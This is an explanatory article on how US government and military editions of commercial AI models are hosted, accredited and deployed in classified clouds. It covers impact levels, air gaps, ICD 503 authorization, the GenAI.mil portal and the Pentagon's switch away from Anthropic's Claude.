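# Government-only editions of frontier AI models in classified US clouds

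## What government editions and classified clouds are

A government edition is a version of a commercial AI model, or of the service around it, that a company offers only to government customers. Some US government editions run on systems that can reach the internet. Others run in classified clouds, which are data centres that commercial cloud companies operate for government data marked Secret or Top Secret, with no connection to the public internet. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Anthropic (Claude) have all supplied the US military.

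Use inside the Defense Department has grown fast. In September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary there, told a conference that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, also reports that Mazol promised to spread frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, across the department's secret and top-secret networks.

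The Defense Department is also called the Department of War. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025), the new name is a secondary title that other agencies must accept. Changing the name permanently requires an act of Congress. The House voted for the change in 2026, according to PBS's *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming*. But the Senate Appropriations Committee's November 2026 spending draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, uses the old name.

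### Classification levels and cloud tiers

The US classifies information at three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to the harm that disclosure would do to national security. Special access programs further restrict some topics to a list of approved people. Much unclassified information is sensitive too. The government calls it controlled unclassified information, which is material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect, such as personnel files.

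The military uses a separate network for each level of sensitivity. NIPRNet carries sensitive unclassified information and connects to the internet through guarded gateways. SIPRNet carries Secret information, and JWICS carries Top Secret information.

A cloud company needs approval for the kind of government data it wants to hold. For civilian agencies, approval runs through FedRAMP, a government-wide program that assesses the security of cloud products against set baselines, the strictest of which is High. The Defense Department starts from the FedRAMP baselines and adds its own requirements, on a scale of "impact levels" (IL). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, defines the levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

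That guide has four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. There were originally six, but DISA dropped levels 1 and 3, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*. IL2 is for public and other low-risk data. IL4 is for controlled unclassified information (CUI). IL5 is for CUI that needs stronger protection and for unclassified data from national security systems (a legal category described below). IL6 is for classified data up to Secret.

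| Data | Cloud tier | Usual network | Basis for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive unclassified, civilian agencies | FedRAMP High | Private or internet connections | FedRAMP |
| Sensitive unclassified, military | IL5 | NIPRNet | FedRAMP High plus Defense Department requirements |
| Confidential and Secret | IL6 | SIPRNet | The IL5 basis plus controls for classified data |
| Top Secret | Top Secret regions | JWICS | Intelligence agencies' rules |

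Moving from IL5 to IL6 changes the hardware as well as the paperwork, because the whole infrastructure must be dedicated to government work and separate from the company's other clouds. The service is therefore no longer open to all customers, but DISA still expects it to be an "exact or close copy" of what the company sells commercially.

DISA's scale ends at Secret. For missions above that level, the guide refers to other policies and notes that the intelligence agencies offer their own approved clouds. Companies cite Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503) there, under which an intelligence agency's official accepts the security risk of a system. OpenAI's models, as sold by Microsoft, have been approved at every tier. *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025) dates the FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approvals to September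 2024 and the Secret and Top Secret approvals to early 2025. Because each tier required a separate decision, a company's statement that a model is "approved for government" doesn't specify which data the model may handle.

### The label "IL7"

Announcements from 2026 often mention a level that is missing from DISA's scale. In May 2026 the department issued a release, under the War Department name, about agreements with eight technology companies to put their AI on its "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments". The release gives no definition of IL7. Andrew Mapes, then a senior official in the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), used the label in the same way when describing plans for GenAI.mil. (The CDAO has since changed its own name: it became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems' *Department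 of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).)

Journalists had to interpret the term IL7 themselves, and their definitions differed. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes it as the level for "highly restricted data". DW reported that IL6 and IL7 networks both handle information up to Secret, which would mean that IL7 allows no higher classification than IL6.

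The cloud companies' compliance pages use the formal scheme. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, refers to levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. Microsoft lists an IL6 approval for its Secret cloud and an ICD 503 authorization for its Top Secret cloud. Mazol, speaking in September, referred to the networks by name rather than by number.

IL7 is not a formal level, at least in the January 2025 guide. It is most likely shorthand for Top Secret systems, and it may or may not include special access programs. An IL6 approval means that DISA has assessed a service against published requirements, but a reader cannot tell from "IL7" which rules applied or which official accepted the risk.

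### What an air gap is in practice

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the internet or to less protected systems, but it can span several distant sites. Microsoft's Secret cloud runs from three regions more than 500 miles apart, and cleared US citizens operate it. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, an IL6 cloud counts as an enclave of SIPRNet, and its processing, storage and management systems may connect only to that network. The tools engineers use to start, repair and monitor the machines are therefore also inside the air gap, so nobody can administer the service from an ordinary office.

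The rules require classified clouds to be physically separated from outside customers, such as private companies, but allow software barriers between federal agencies. A model in a Secret cloud can therefore serve several agencies from shared hardware.

Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into an air-gapped Top Secret cloud in May 2024, though the government still had to accredit it before anyone could use it for real work. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, says in DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) that anyone with an internet connection is "always having to defend against people probing". Isolation removes that kind of attack. It also closes the channels that software suppliers normally rely on, so usage records do not reach the developer automatically, and someone must bring in each new version of the model under the government's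 procedures.

None of this applies at IL5, where users connect through NIPRNet, which reaches the internet through gateways. A government edition at that level may differ from the commercial product mainly in who can log in and where the data is stored.

### National security systems in law

US law also defines a separate category, the national security system, that spans the tiers. *National security system*, a glossary entry from the government's standards institute, NIST, reproduces the statutory text. The category covers any information system that an agency, or a contractor on its behalf, uses or operates and that meets either of two tests. A system meets the first if it involves intelligence activities, cryptology for national security, command and control of forces, or equipment integral to a weapon, or if it is critical to directly fulfilling a military or intelligence mission. It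 meets the second if procedures for classified information protect it at all times, whatever its function.

The statute exempts routine business software, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel systems, but only from the "critical to a mission" part of the functional test. A chatbot that drafts personnel forms on an unclassified network can therefore fall outside the definition of a national security system. If the department puts the same chatbot on SIPRNet, it meets the definition under the secrecy test. Every model in a classified cloud is therefore part of a national security system, including those that summarise travel claims, and so are some unclassified models.

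The category matters because many rules for civilian government technology exempt it. FedRAMP's baselines, for example, do not address national security systems, which fall under an interagency body, the Committee on National Security Systems. The definition varies slightly between statutes. The U.S. Code's *Applicability to national security systems* (2023), from the title on managing government technology, refers to systems "operated by the Federal Government" and does not mention contractors in that phrase. That difference could lead to a legal dispute over a cloud that Amazon or Microsoft operates.

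### Developer, host, integrator and user

A model in a classified cloud usually involves three kinds of company: a developer that trained the model, a host that runs the cloud, and an integrator that builds the model into software that an agency's staff can use. One company can hold more than one role, as Google does when it runs its Gemini models in its own cloud. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) uses "mission owner" for the government program manager who picks a cloud service and sets it up for a particular job.

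Phillips names OpenAI as developer, Microsoft as host, and Palantir as integrator. Palantir was an early adopter of the OpenAI service in both the Secret and the Top Secret cloud. Suppose an analyst on the Secret network opens a Palantir program and asks which ships left a certain port last week. The program finds the port reports that the analyst has permission to read and attaches them to the question. It sends the combined text to Microsoft's Secret cloud, where a copy of OpenAI's model writes an answer on Microsoft's machines. The program then shows the analyst the answer with links to the reports. The text never reaches a computer that OpenAI runs.

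The chain makes responsibility harder to trace. DISA describes a similar case in which one company's software runs on a second company's cloud inside a third company's data centre. All three must meet the requirements that apply to them, and the company with the government contract is responsible for the whole arrangement. The mission owner's share depends on what the agency bought. If it bought bare computing capacity, the mission owner must secure the operating system and everything above it. If it bought a finished application, the provider secures nearly all of that, and the mission owner sets the policy for using the application. These duties cover the security of data and machines, but not the quality of a model's answers or whether a given use of it is wise.

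An integrator's software can also stay in use after the model inside it is replaced. Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data-analysis program. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the department switched Maven to other developers' models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that users there now had ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Apart from the dispute, Michael argued for using several suppliers because the leading model changes so often that a military with only one risks being stuck with a weaker model.

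### The ordinary commercial service

When a business buys access to a model directly from its developer, by contrast, the developer runs the model on computers it owns or rents and receives every question there. It can scan that traffic for misuse, within the limits of its privacy terms, and can suspend an account in minutes. It can also retrain the model, tighten a filter or retire a version, and the change reaches all customers whether they want it or not. The developer can enforce its usage policy, the written rules on what customers may do, largely because it has these powers.

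A developer's safeguards against misuse weaken as soon as a host comes between the developer and the customer. In the GPT-4 period, Microsoft offered US agencies a design that kept their data and applications in a government cloud but sent each question over an encrypted link to models in the commercial cloud. Microsoft, as host, ran the content filters and stored questions and answers unless it had approved a customer's request to turn logging off. It recommended that government customers make that request so that no record would remain in the commercial cloud. Agencies had good reason to agree, since a log of official questions is itself sensitive, but this made a main source of evidence about misuse optional even on an unclassified, online system.

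Commercial models also face scrutiny from people with no contract. A researcher can open an account and test the same model that everyone else uses. Customers post its worst answers, reporters investigate them, and a court can order a company to hand over its records. In a classified cloud, all users hold clearances, and disclosing much of what they see is a crime. The government also has reason not to want a supplier to control the model, since a commander cannot plan around a tool that a company might suspend or alter during an operation. Once a model has moved into such a cloud, which of the developer's powers to monitor, change and stop it remain, who holds the rest, and which public checks still apply?

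## The products and where each one runs

Four developers sell AI to the US government under six main product names, most of which refer to unclassified services. Anthropic built Claude Gov for classified systems. The versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok that the Defense Department has opened to its whole workforce handle only unclassified data. OpenAI for Government is a sales effort rather than software.

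A government edition can differ from the commercial product in its model or only in the service around it. The model is the trained network, a large file of numbers that turns a question into an answer. The service is everything else: the login, the storage for files and old conversations, the filters, and the standing instructions that the software adds to each question. Vendors use the word "custom" both when they train the network further for a government customer and when they put the same network in a different cloud behind a different login.

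### Claude Gov

Anthropic announced Claude Gov on June 6, 2025. Agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Only national security customers who work in classified environments can get it.

Of the six offerings, Claude Gov has the strongest claim to be a different model. Anthropic calls it a custom set of models and says they understand intelligence and defence documents better, perform better in languages and dialects that matter to the agencies, interpret cybersecurity data better and refuse less often when handling classified material. Anthropic did not explain how it made these changes.

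It also didn't name the agencies or the company whose cloud the models run in. "The highest level of U.S. national security" is not a classification level. The text supports only "classified", although Top Secret is the natural reading. The best-known classified use of Claude was inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, but press reports on Maven refer only to "Claude", so it is unclear from them whether Maven ran Claude Gov or the commercial model.

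### ChatGPT Gov, OpenAI for Government and ChatGPT Mil

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 for US government agencies. An agency installs it in its own section of Microsoft's commercial or government-only Azure cloud, so it controls the stored conversations. ChatGPT Gov is a different service that uses OpenAI's ordinary models, and it is meant for sensitive unclassified data.

OpenAI for Government followed in June 2025. Chomsky, in *U.S. Department of War's GenAI.mil reaches one million users*, describes it as "a dedicated initiative" for public-sector workers, launched with a Defense Department pilot worth up to $200 million. It has no host or classification level because it is the name of a seller rather than a system. In February 2026, OpenAI announced under this name that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal.

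That announcement led to ChatGPT Mil. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised a custom version of ChatGPT for unclassified work, running in "authorized government cloud infrastructure" whose owner it did not name. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported a launch date in early July in their June article *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, but the department did not open the service until August 31.

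ChatGPT Mil has approval for IL5, the top tier for unclassified data. According to the Department of War's launch release, it offers chat, file handling, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that a user sets up for a particular job. In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), a person familiar with the work at OpenAI gives filling out travel forms as an example of a job worth setting one up for.

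It is less clear whether the model itself differs from the public one. Breaking Defense (2026) described all three AIs chosen for GenAI.mil as modified versions of publicly available models. In their official descriptions, OpenAI mentions safeguards "at the model and platform level" and the department advertises "a familiar commercial experience", but neither mentions further training. On this evidence, ChatGPT Mil is a different service, and any changes to the model are undocumented.

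OpenAI also promised that data from GenAI.mil would stay in the government environment and would not be used to train its "public or commercial models". The training promise does not cover models that OpenAI might build only for the government.

ChatGPT Mil is available only up to IL5, but OpenAI's models reach classified networks by other routes. Microsoft sells them in its Secret and Top Secret clouds, so an analyst can use one on Top Secret data. Maven's users now have ChatGPT too.

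### Gemini for Government and Grok for Government

Google began selling Gemini for Government to federal agencies in August 2025. On December 9 it became the first AI product on GenAI.mil, where it runs at IL5. Google both develops the model and hosts it through its cloud business.

Unlike an air-gapped model in a classified cloud, Gemini for Government can consult the live web. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), it can check its answers against Google Search. It also retrieves relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The department claims that this "dramatically reduces" the risk of invented answers, but gives no figures.

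xAI introduced the name Grok for Government in July 2025. In December of that year the department signed an agreement to put xAI's models on GenAI.mil at IL5, with a first deployment planned for early 2026. The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* also promised users "real-time global insights" from X, the social network. Some press reports took the agreement for a launch: Breaking Defense wrote in February that the portal had added Grok just before Christmas. In fact Grok went live on August 31, 2026, the same day as ChatGPT Mil.

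By then the supplier's name had changed because of a merger. SpaceX now includes xAI, as the Office of Senator Warren notes in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). The Department of War's release credits the product to "Starshield AI", after SpaceX's brand for government work, while Fortune (2026) names the company that runs Grok as SpaceXAI. Anyone tracing Grok through contract records therefore has to search under several names.

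The August release lists three reasoning modes (Auto, Fast and Expert), customizable workspaces and reusable "playbooks" that store an organisation's know-how. It gives supply-chain management and market research for purchasing staff as typical uses. It does not mention the feed from X or identify a host.

| Offering | Launch | Buyer | Host | Highest level documented | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
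| Claude Gov | Announced June 2025, already in use | National security agencies, unnamed | Not named | Classified, exact level not stated | Different models |
| ChatGPT Gov | January 2025 | Government agencies | Microsoft Azure, in the agency's own section | Sensitive unclassified | Different service, same models |
| OpenAI for Government | June 2025 | Government bodies generally | None | None | Sales effort |
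| ChatGPT Mil | August 31, 2026 | Defense Department | Government cloud, owner not named | IL5 (unclassified) | Different service, any model changes undocumented |
| Gemini for Government | August 2025; on GenAI.mil from December 9, 2025 | Federal agencies, including the Defense Department | Google | IL5 (unclassified) | Different service, any model changes undocumented |
| Grok for Government | July 2025; on GenAI.mil from August 31, 2026 | Defense Department | Not named | IL5 (unclassified) | Different service, any model changes undocumented |

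### GenAI.mil

Military and civilian staff of the Defense Department, and its contractors, use these IL5 products through the website GenAI.mil. To open it, a user needs a common access card (the military's electronic ID) and a computer on the unclassified network. Users may not paste Secret documents into the site, and according to Joint Base San Antonio, a green banner at the top of the page reminds them what they may and may not share.

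Before the portal opened, the department's staff used a mix of tools. Some used models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and other places, which James Mazol, the deputy under secretary, called "homebrew". The Army ran its own workspace, built on software from the company Ask Sage. All the services have since adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred system, and the Air Force said it was phasing out its older ones.

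The department's published user counts don't all measure the same thing. The portal passed one million unique users in two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The total was over 1.3 million by May 2026 and over 1.7 million by the end of August. These three figures are cumulative, so they include people who logged in only once.

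Officials have sometimes presented the totals as daily use. In June, Under Secretary Emil Michael said one and a half million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026), but he was probably quoting the cumulative count. In September, Mazol said about half a million people use it "pretty much every day".

Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported a weekly count higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the portal. Mazol may have been repeating the August total, or the two officials may have been counting different groups. The safer figures are 1.7 million people who had tried the portal by the end of August and about 500,000 regular users in September.

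The number of users is also a poor measure of what they can do with it. In May the department credited them with "hundreds of thousands" of agents, software that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps. But in September an official with access complained to Vincent about being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil at all. The official also could not connect other software to the portal or use it inside an email inbox. The department may have been counting simple saved assistants as agents, while the official wanted software that can act in other programs.

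The same official pays for Claude at home and claimed to finish work there in 20 minutes that takes four hours on government systems. Another official was happier and now won't review staff work that hasn't been through an AI at least once.

Computing power may limit further growth. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told the September conference that the spread of AI "scares me, mainly because of capacity", according to Harper. Stanley wants the department to match model size to the job, which would mean using smaller, cheaper models for simple tasks.

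In December 2025, officials named Claude as one of the models coming to GenAI.mil, but the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan. The portal is by far the most widely used part of the department's AI effort, but it has never offered Claude, the model the department's classified systems depended on most.

### The contracts for military and classified work

On July 14, 2025, the CDAO, the department's AI office, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, but the department had not committed to spending that much. OpenAI's is presumably the pilot contract it had announced in June, since the customer and ceiling are the same.

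The contracts paid for development work rather than a particular product. CDAO (2025) said their purpose was to build "agentic AI workflows" for warfighting, intelligence and office work. The announcement did not specify a classification level. It also listed ways staff could already access commercial models, including through Maven and the Army's workspace.

The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies in the May 1, 2026 agreements on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight were to deploy their technology at both IL6 (Secret) and the loosely defined "IL7". The technology was for "lawful operational use", a phrase that reflects the department's position in its argument with Anthropic over limits.

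Google, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) remain from the July 2025 list, but Anthropic is missing. Three of the newcomers, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, are cloud companies that can host other firms' models. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on and also publishes its own models. Reflection is a startup that Nvidia backs.

Michael told CNBC that the group included "open source" suppliers, which was new for the department. He presumably meant Nvidia and Reflection. Anyone can copy and run a model published this way, so the department could keep using and altering its copy without the developer's cooperation. The developer therefore has even less control over an open model than over a closed model in an air-gapped cloud.

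The agreements were an early step, although headlines described the companies as cleared for classified networks. The letter from Warren's office more carefully describes the arrangement as a plan to integrate the models. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies had contracts while others were still working out the details. The department gave no prices or availability dates for any model. Oracle joined hours after the first announcement, which had listed seven firms.

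By September at least two of the developers, OpenAI and xAI, had models in classified use through Maven. Later that month, Mazol still described spreading frontier models across the Secret and Top Secret networks as a future step. Classified access was therefore further along in particular programs such as Maven than in any classified equivalent of GenAI.mil. Maven is also much smaller than GenAI.mil, with more than 100,000 users in September, according to a Pentagon official.

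### The move away from Claude

On February 27, 2026, the department moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, an official finding that buying from a company endangers national security. Anthropic had refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude in classified military systems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). OpenAI later had to amend the agreement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

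The Defense Department signed a contract for a replacement much faster than it could install one. In mid-March Stanley said it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products, which the military was then using in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The department originally aimed to remove all of them by the end of August. It missed that date because Claude was built into so many systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of BBC reporting.

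On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Maven work had moved first. Michael did not specify whether the 90% referred to systems, users or volume of use, so the remaining tenth could have been a few minor tools or the ones hardest to replace.

The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, a story Prensa Libre carried as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). A week later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, confirmed this, saying Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026).

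There is good evidence that the switch happened, since the BBC, the department and Palantir agree on it, but the evidence that it had no drawbacks is weaker. Palantir sells Maven and has reason to reassure its customers, and Michael had been arguing for months that the department didn't need Anthropic. Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both", but he cited no test results for either claim.

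The episode bears on how much power a developer has once its model is in classified use. Anthropic could not insist on its terms and keep its place. But the department needed about seven months to remove a model it had declared a security risk, and during that time it kept relying on a supplier it had publicly rejected.

### Intelligence agencies

Less is public about the intelligence agencies. In May 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the administration's attempt to ban the company. Breaking Defense, which relayed the report, noted that the model was said to have significant cyber warfare capabilities. The NSA is part of both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so a complete withdrawal from Anthropic's products should have included it. Accounts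 of the October withdrawal focus on Claude and Maven and don't make clear whether it included the NSA.

For agencies outside the department, such as the CIA, the record consists mostly of permissions and general descriptions. Microsoft's authorization for its Top Secret cloud allows intelligence agencies to use OpenAI's models there but doesn't identify any that do. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov includes intelligence analysis among the uses without naming a customer.

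Mythos was not yet on public sale when the NSA was reported to be using it, and it carried none of the government product names. A list of government editions will therefore miss some of the models agencies run. When a model is not on public sale, outside researchers cannot test a commercial version to estimate how the government's copy behaves.

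## How a model gets into a classified cloud

A developer delivers a model to a classified cloud as a set of files. The host installs the files on air-gapped computers, an assessor checks the security of the resulting service, and a government official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. An agency can then connect its own data. When the developer releases a newer model, much of this process happens again.

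The developer may first need a security clearance. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. That figure comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit over its supply-chain-risk designation. The ruling also describes how the Defense Department takes in a new model, based largely on Anthropic's statements to the court, which the government did not dispute.

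### Packaging the model and crossing the air gap

The main part of the package is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. To use them, a host also needs serving software, which loads the weights onto many chips, queues users' questions and returns the answers. This software can download missing components on an ordinary network but not inside an air gap, so the package must contain everything the model needs to run. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that Microsoft moved GPT-4 into its Top Secret cloud together with the "key elements that support it".

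Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes the delivery of a model to a government laboratory rather than a commercial cloud. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, with armed guards and the weights of OpenAI's o3 model in several locked metal briefcases. The guards probably protected OpenAI's interests as much as the laboratory's, since anyone who copies the weights has the model.

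Los Alamos put o3 on Venado, a supercomputer it shares with two other nuclear weapons laboratories. By late August 2025, Venado was running the model on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The move to that network cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using Venado.

Microsoft doesn't explain in its announcements how a model's weights reach its classified clouds. Agencies commonly bring software into classified networks on approved disks or through one-way links, and scan it for malware on the way in. Model weights presumably travel in a similar way.

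The developer's part can end when it hands over the model. The court found that Anthropic's role in putting Claude on the department's systems was limited to giving the model to the department or its main contractor.

### Installing it on the host's hardware

The host needs suitable computers inside the air gap before the weights arrive. Microsoft opened its Top Secret cloud to customers in August 2021, according to *Microsoft Goes Live with 'Top Secret' Azure Cloud for Feds* (Waters, 2021). The company took almost three more years to put a large language model there, which included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. Microsoft's *Unlocking New Possibilities* reports that the company has since added Nvidia's H200 AI chips to both its Secret and Top Secret clouds.

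A classified cloud can use only the machines inside its boundary, so that hardware limits which models an agency can run and how many people can use them. It can't move a busy service onto spare machines elsewhere, as a commercial cloud can.

Once installed, the model can read the files and questions that users give it, but it does not learn from them. Chappell, whose team at Microsoft ran the GPT-4 project, told Manson that this prevents the model from absorbing secrets from one user's questions and revealing them to another.

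### The two authorization routes

Which officials must approve the service depends on the data. For Top Secret work in the intelligence agencies, the rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 503. The current version, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, took effect in October 2024. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies.)

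Under ICD 503, the head of each agency names an authorizing official, who is normally the agency's chief information officer and must be a government employee. The authorizing official appoints a security assessor to examine the system, and the assessor cannot also approve the system. The official then authorizes the system, authorizes it with conditions or refuses, and must explain the decision in writing. For services that all the intelligence agencies share, the intelligence community's chief information officer makes the decision or delegates it.

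An agency should normally accept another agency's assessment without repeating the tests, although its own authorizing official can require more testing. This saves months of duplicate work, but it can also lead several agencies to rely on a weak assessment. The directive states that a risk one agency accepts is "effectively accepted" by all of them.

For Secret work in the Defense Department, DISA assesses the cloud service against IL6 and grants a provisional authorization. It is provisional because it covers only the cloud service, so an agency that builds a system on that service still needs its own official to authorize the system.

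IL6 builds on FedRAMP controls, which come from a NIST catalogue covering security matters such as accounts and logins, encryption, audit records and staff screening. Phillips announced the IL6 authorization for OpenAI's models but did not say what DISA examined in them.

| Subject | ICD 503 (Top Secret) | DISA authorization at IL6 (Secret) |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Continuous verification of users, even inside the network | Connection only to SIPRNet, plus controls on accounts and logins |
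| Encryption | Left to separate intelligence community standards | Controls on stored and transmitted data |
| Logging | Continuous monitoring; on shared systems, records that identify each user | Audit records |
| Personnel | Government employees make the decisions; insider-threat staff help check the audit records | Screening and clearance of the host's staff |
| Model behaviour | Not mentioned | No family of controls devoted to it |

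Neither set of rules requires anyone to test how a model behaves. ICD 503 doesn't mention artificial intelligence, which the intelligence agencies cover in a separate directive, ICD 505, listed in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*. An authorizing official could still raise a concern about a model's answers, because ICD 503 directs officials to weigh operational performance, civil liberties and privacy alongside security. But a model that invents facts could pass both assessments if the service around it kept intruders out and recorded who used it.

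The Defense Department, at least, also tests how models behave. According to the court, the department and the cloud provider evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. An authorization to operate is therefore good evidence about a service's security, but judging the model's reliability requires the results of the separate evaluation.

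### Connecting the model to agency data

An authorized model has no information about an agency's files until software from the agency or an integrator supplies them, as in the example of the ship reports. ICD 503 separates permission to use a system from permission to see data. An agency that accepts another agency's assessment of a model does not gain access to the other agency's files.

An agency can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the agency's own examples. Reports conflict on whether this was possible in the GPT-4 project. Chappell told DefenseScoop that agencies could fine-tune the model, but Defense One's *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'* reported that the air gap prevented users from training it on new information.

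Chappell's account is more convincing. A model can be trained behind an air gap if there are enough chips there, and Microsoft later said that customers of its Top Secret service can fine-tune models with their own data. Defense One may have meant that the model does not learn from everyday use. Fine-tuning matters for testing because the agency is then no longer running exactly the model that the developer supplied.

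How much the model can do depends on these connections. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that in early 2026 Claude was in effect a chatbot on top of existing military software. Kahn said it had no connection to anything that could carry out an action, such as a weapon command.

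The connections also explain why replacing a model takes so long. A source close to Palantir told the magazine that swapping one model for another is simple. But staff must then reconnect each tool that depended on the old model, and the new one must pass its own security reviews. Kahn described software changes at the Pentagon as "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

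### Approving an update

According to the court, Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model that completely replaces the old one, whereas a company can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines of code. The host and the department repeat their tests before the new model goes into use, so the government can look for unwanted changes and keep the old version for as long as it likes.

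It is less clear whether each new model needs a new security authorization. Anthropic's *Claude for government* says that FedRAMP and the impact levels apply to cloud services, and that a model is only a software component inside one. On that view, a cloud service's authorization would cover any model it runs. But the same page says that Amazon's government cloud for unclassified data authorizes each Claude model separately. FedScoop's *Claude, Llama can now be used with highly sensitive data* also describes an approval for named models.

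Microsoft's classified authorizations name the Azure OpenAI Service as a whole. When Microsoft added GPT-5.2 to that service in January 2026, its announcement did not mention a new authorization. The government may have reviewed the model without publicity or treated the new version as a change within a service it had already approved.

### GPT-4 in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud

The whole sequence took Microsoft about 18 months the first time, with GPT-4. The project began in 2022, and its length would put the start around November, about four months before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public. Chappell's team was not sure at first how to do it.

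The model went live in the Top Secret cloud on May 2, 2024, and Microsoft announced it five days later. It could already answer questions, and about 10,000 people could in theory have accessed it. But it was there only for testing, according to DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*. Chappell would not predict an approval date because the government controlled that part of the process.

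Approval took another eight and a half months. On January 16, 2025, Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced ICD 503 authorization for 26 products, including the Azure OpenAI Service. By then the service offered GPT-4o, a newer model. DISA granted IL6 authorization in early February, and Microsoft announced it in April.

OpenAI's models had approval for Top Secret data before they had it for Secret data. This was possible because different officials run the two approval routes, and a service can attempt either one first.

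The engineering took about twice as long as the approval, so faster paperwork alone would have saved limited time. However, Microsoft did not have to repeat much of the engineering for later models.

### How far classified versions lag behind

OpenAI's commercial releases provide a way to measure the delay.

| Model | Public release | Classified milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Live for testing in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, May 2024 | Nearly 14 months |
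| GPT-4o | May 2024 | ICD 503 authorization announced for the service offering it, January 2025 | 8 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Running on a classified network at Los Alamos, August 2025 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Available in Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds, January 2026 | 5 weeks |

The delay has clearly shrunk, but the milestones aren't equivalent. GPT-4 was only on trial in May 2024. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) calls the newer model "available". Availability doesn't show when any agency approved its own system or began real work with the model. Microsoft attributes what it calls an accelerated release to demand from its government customers.

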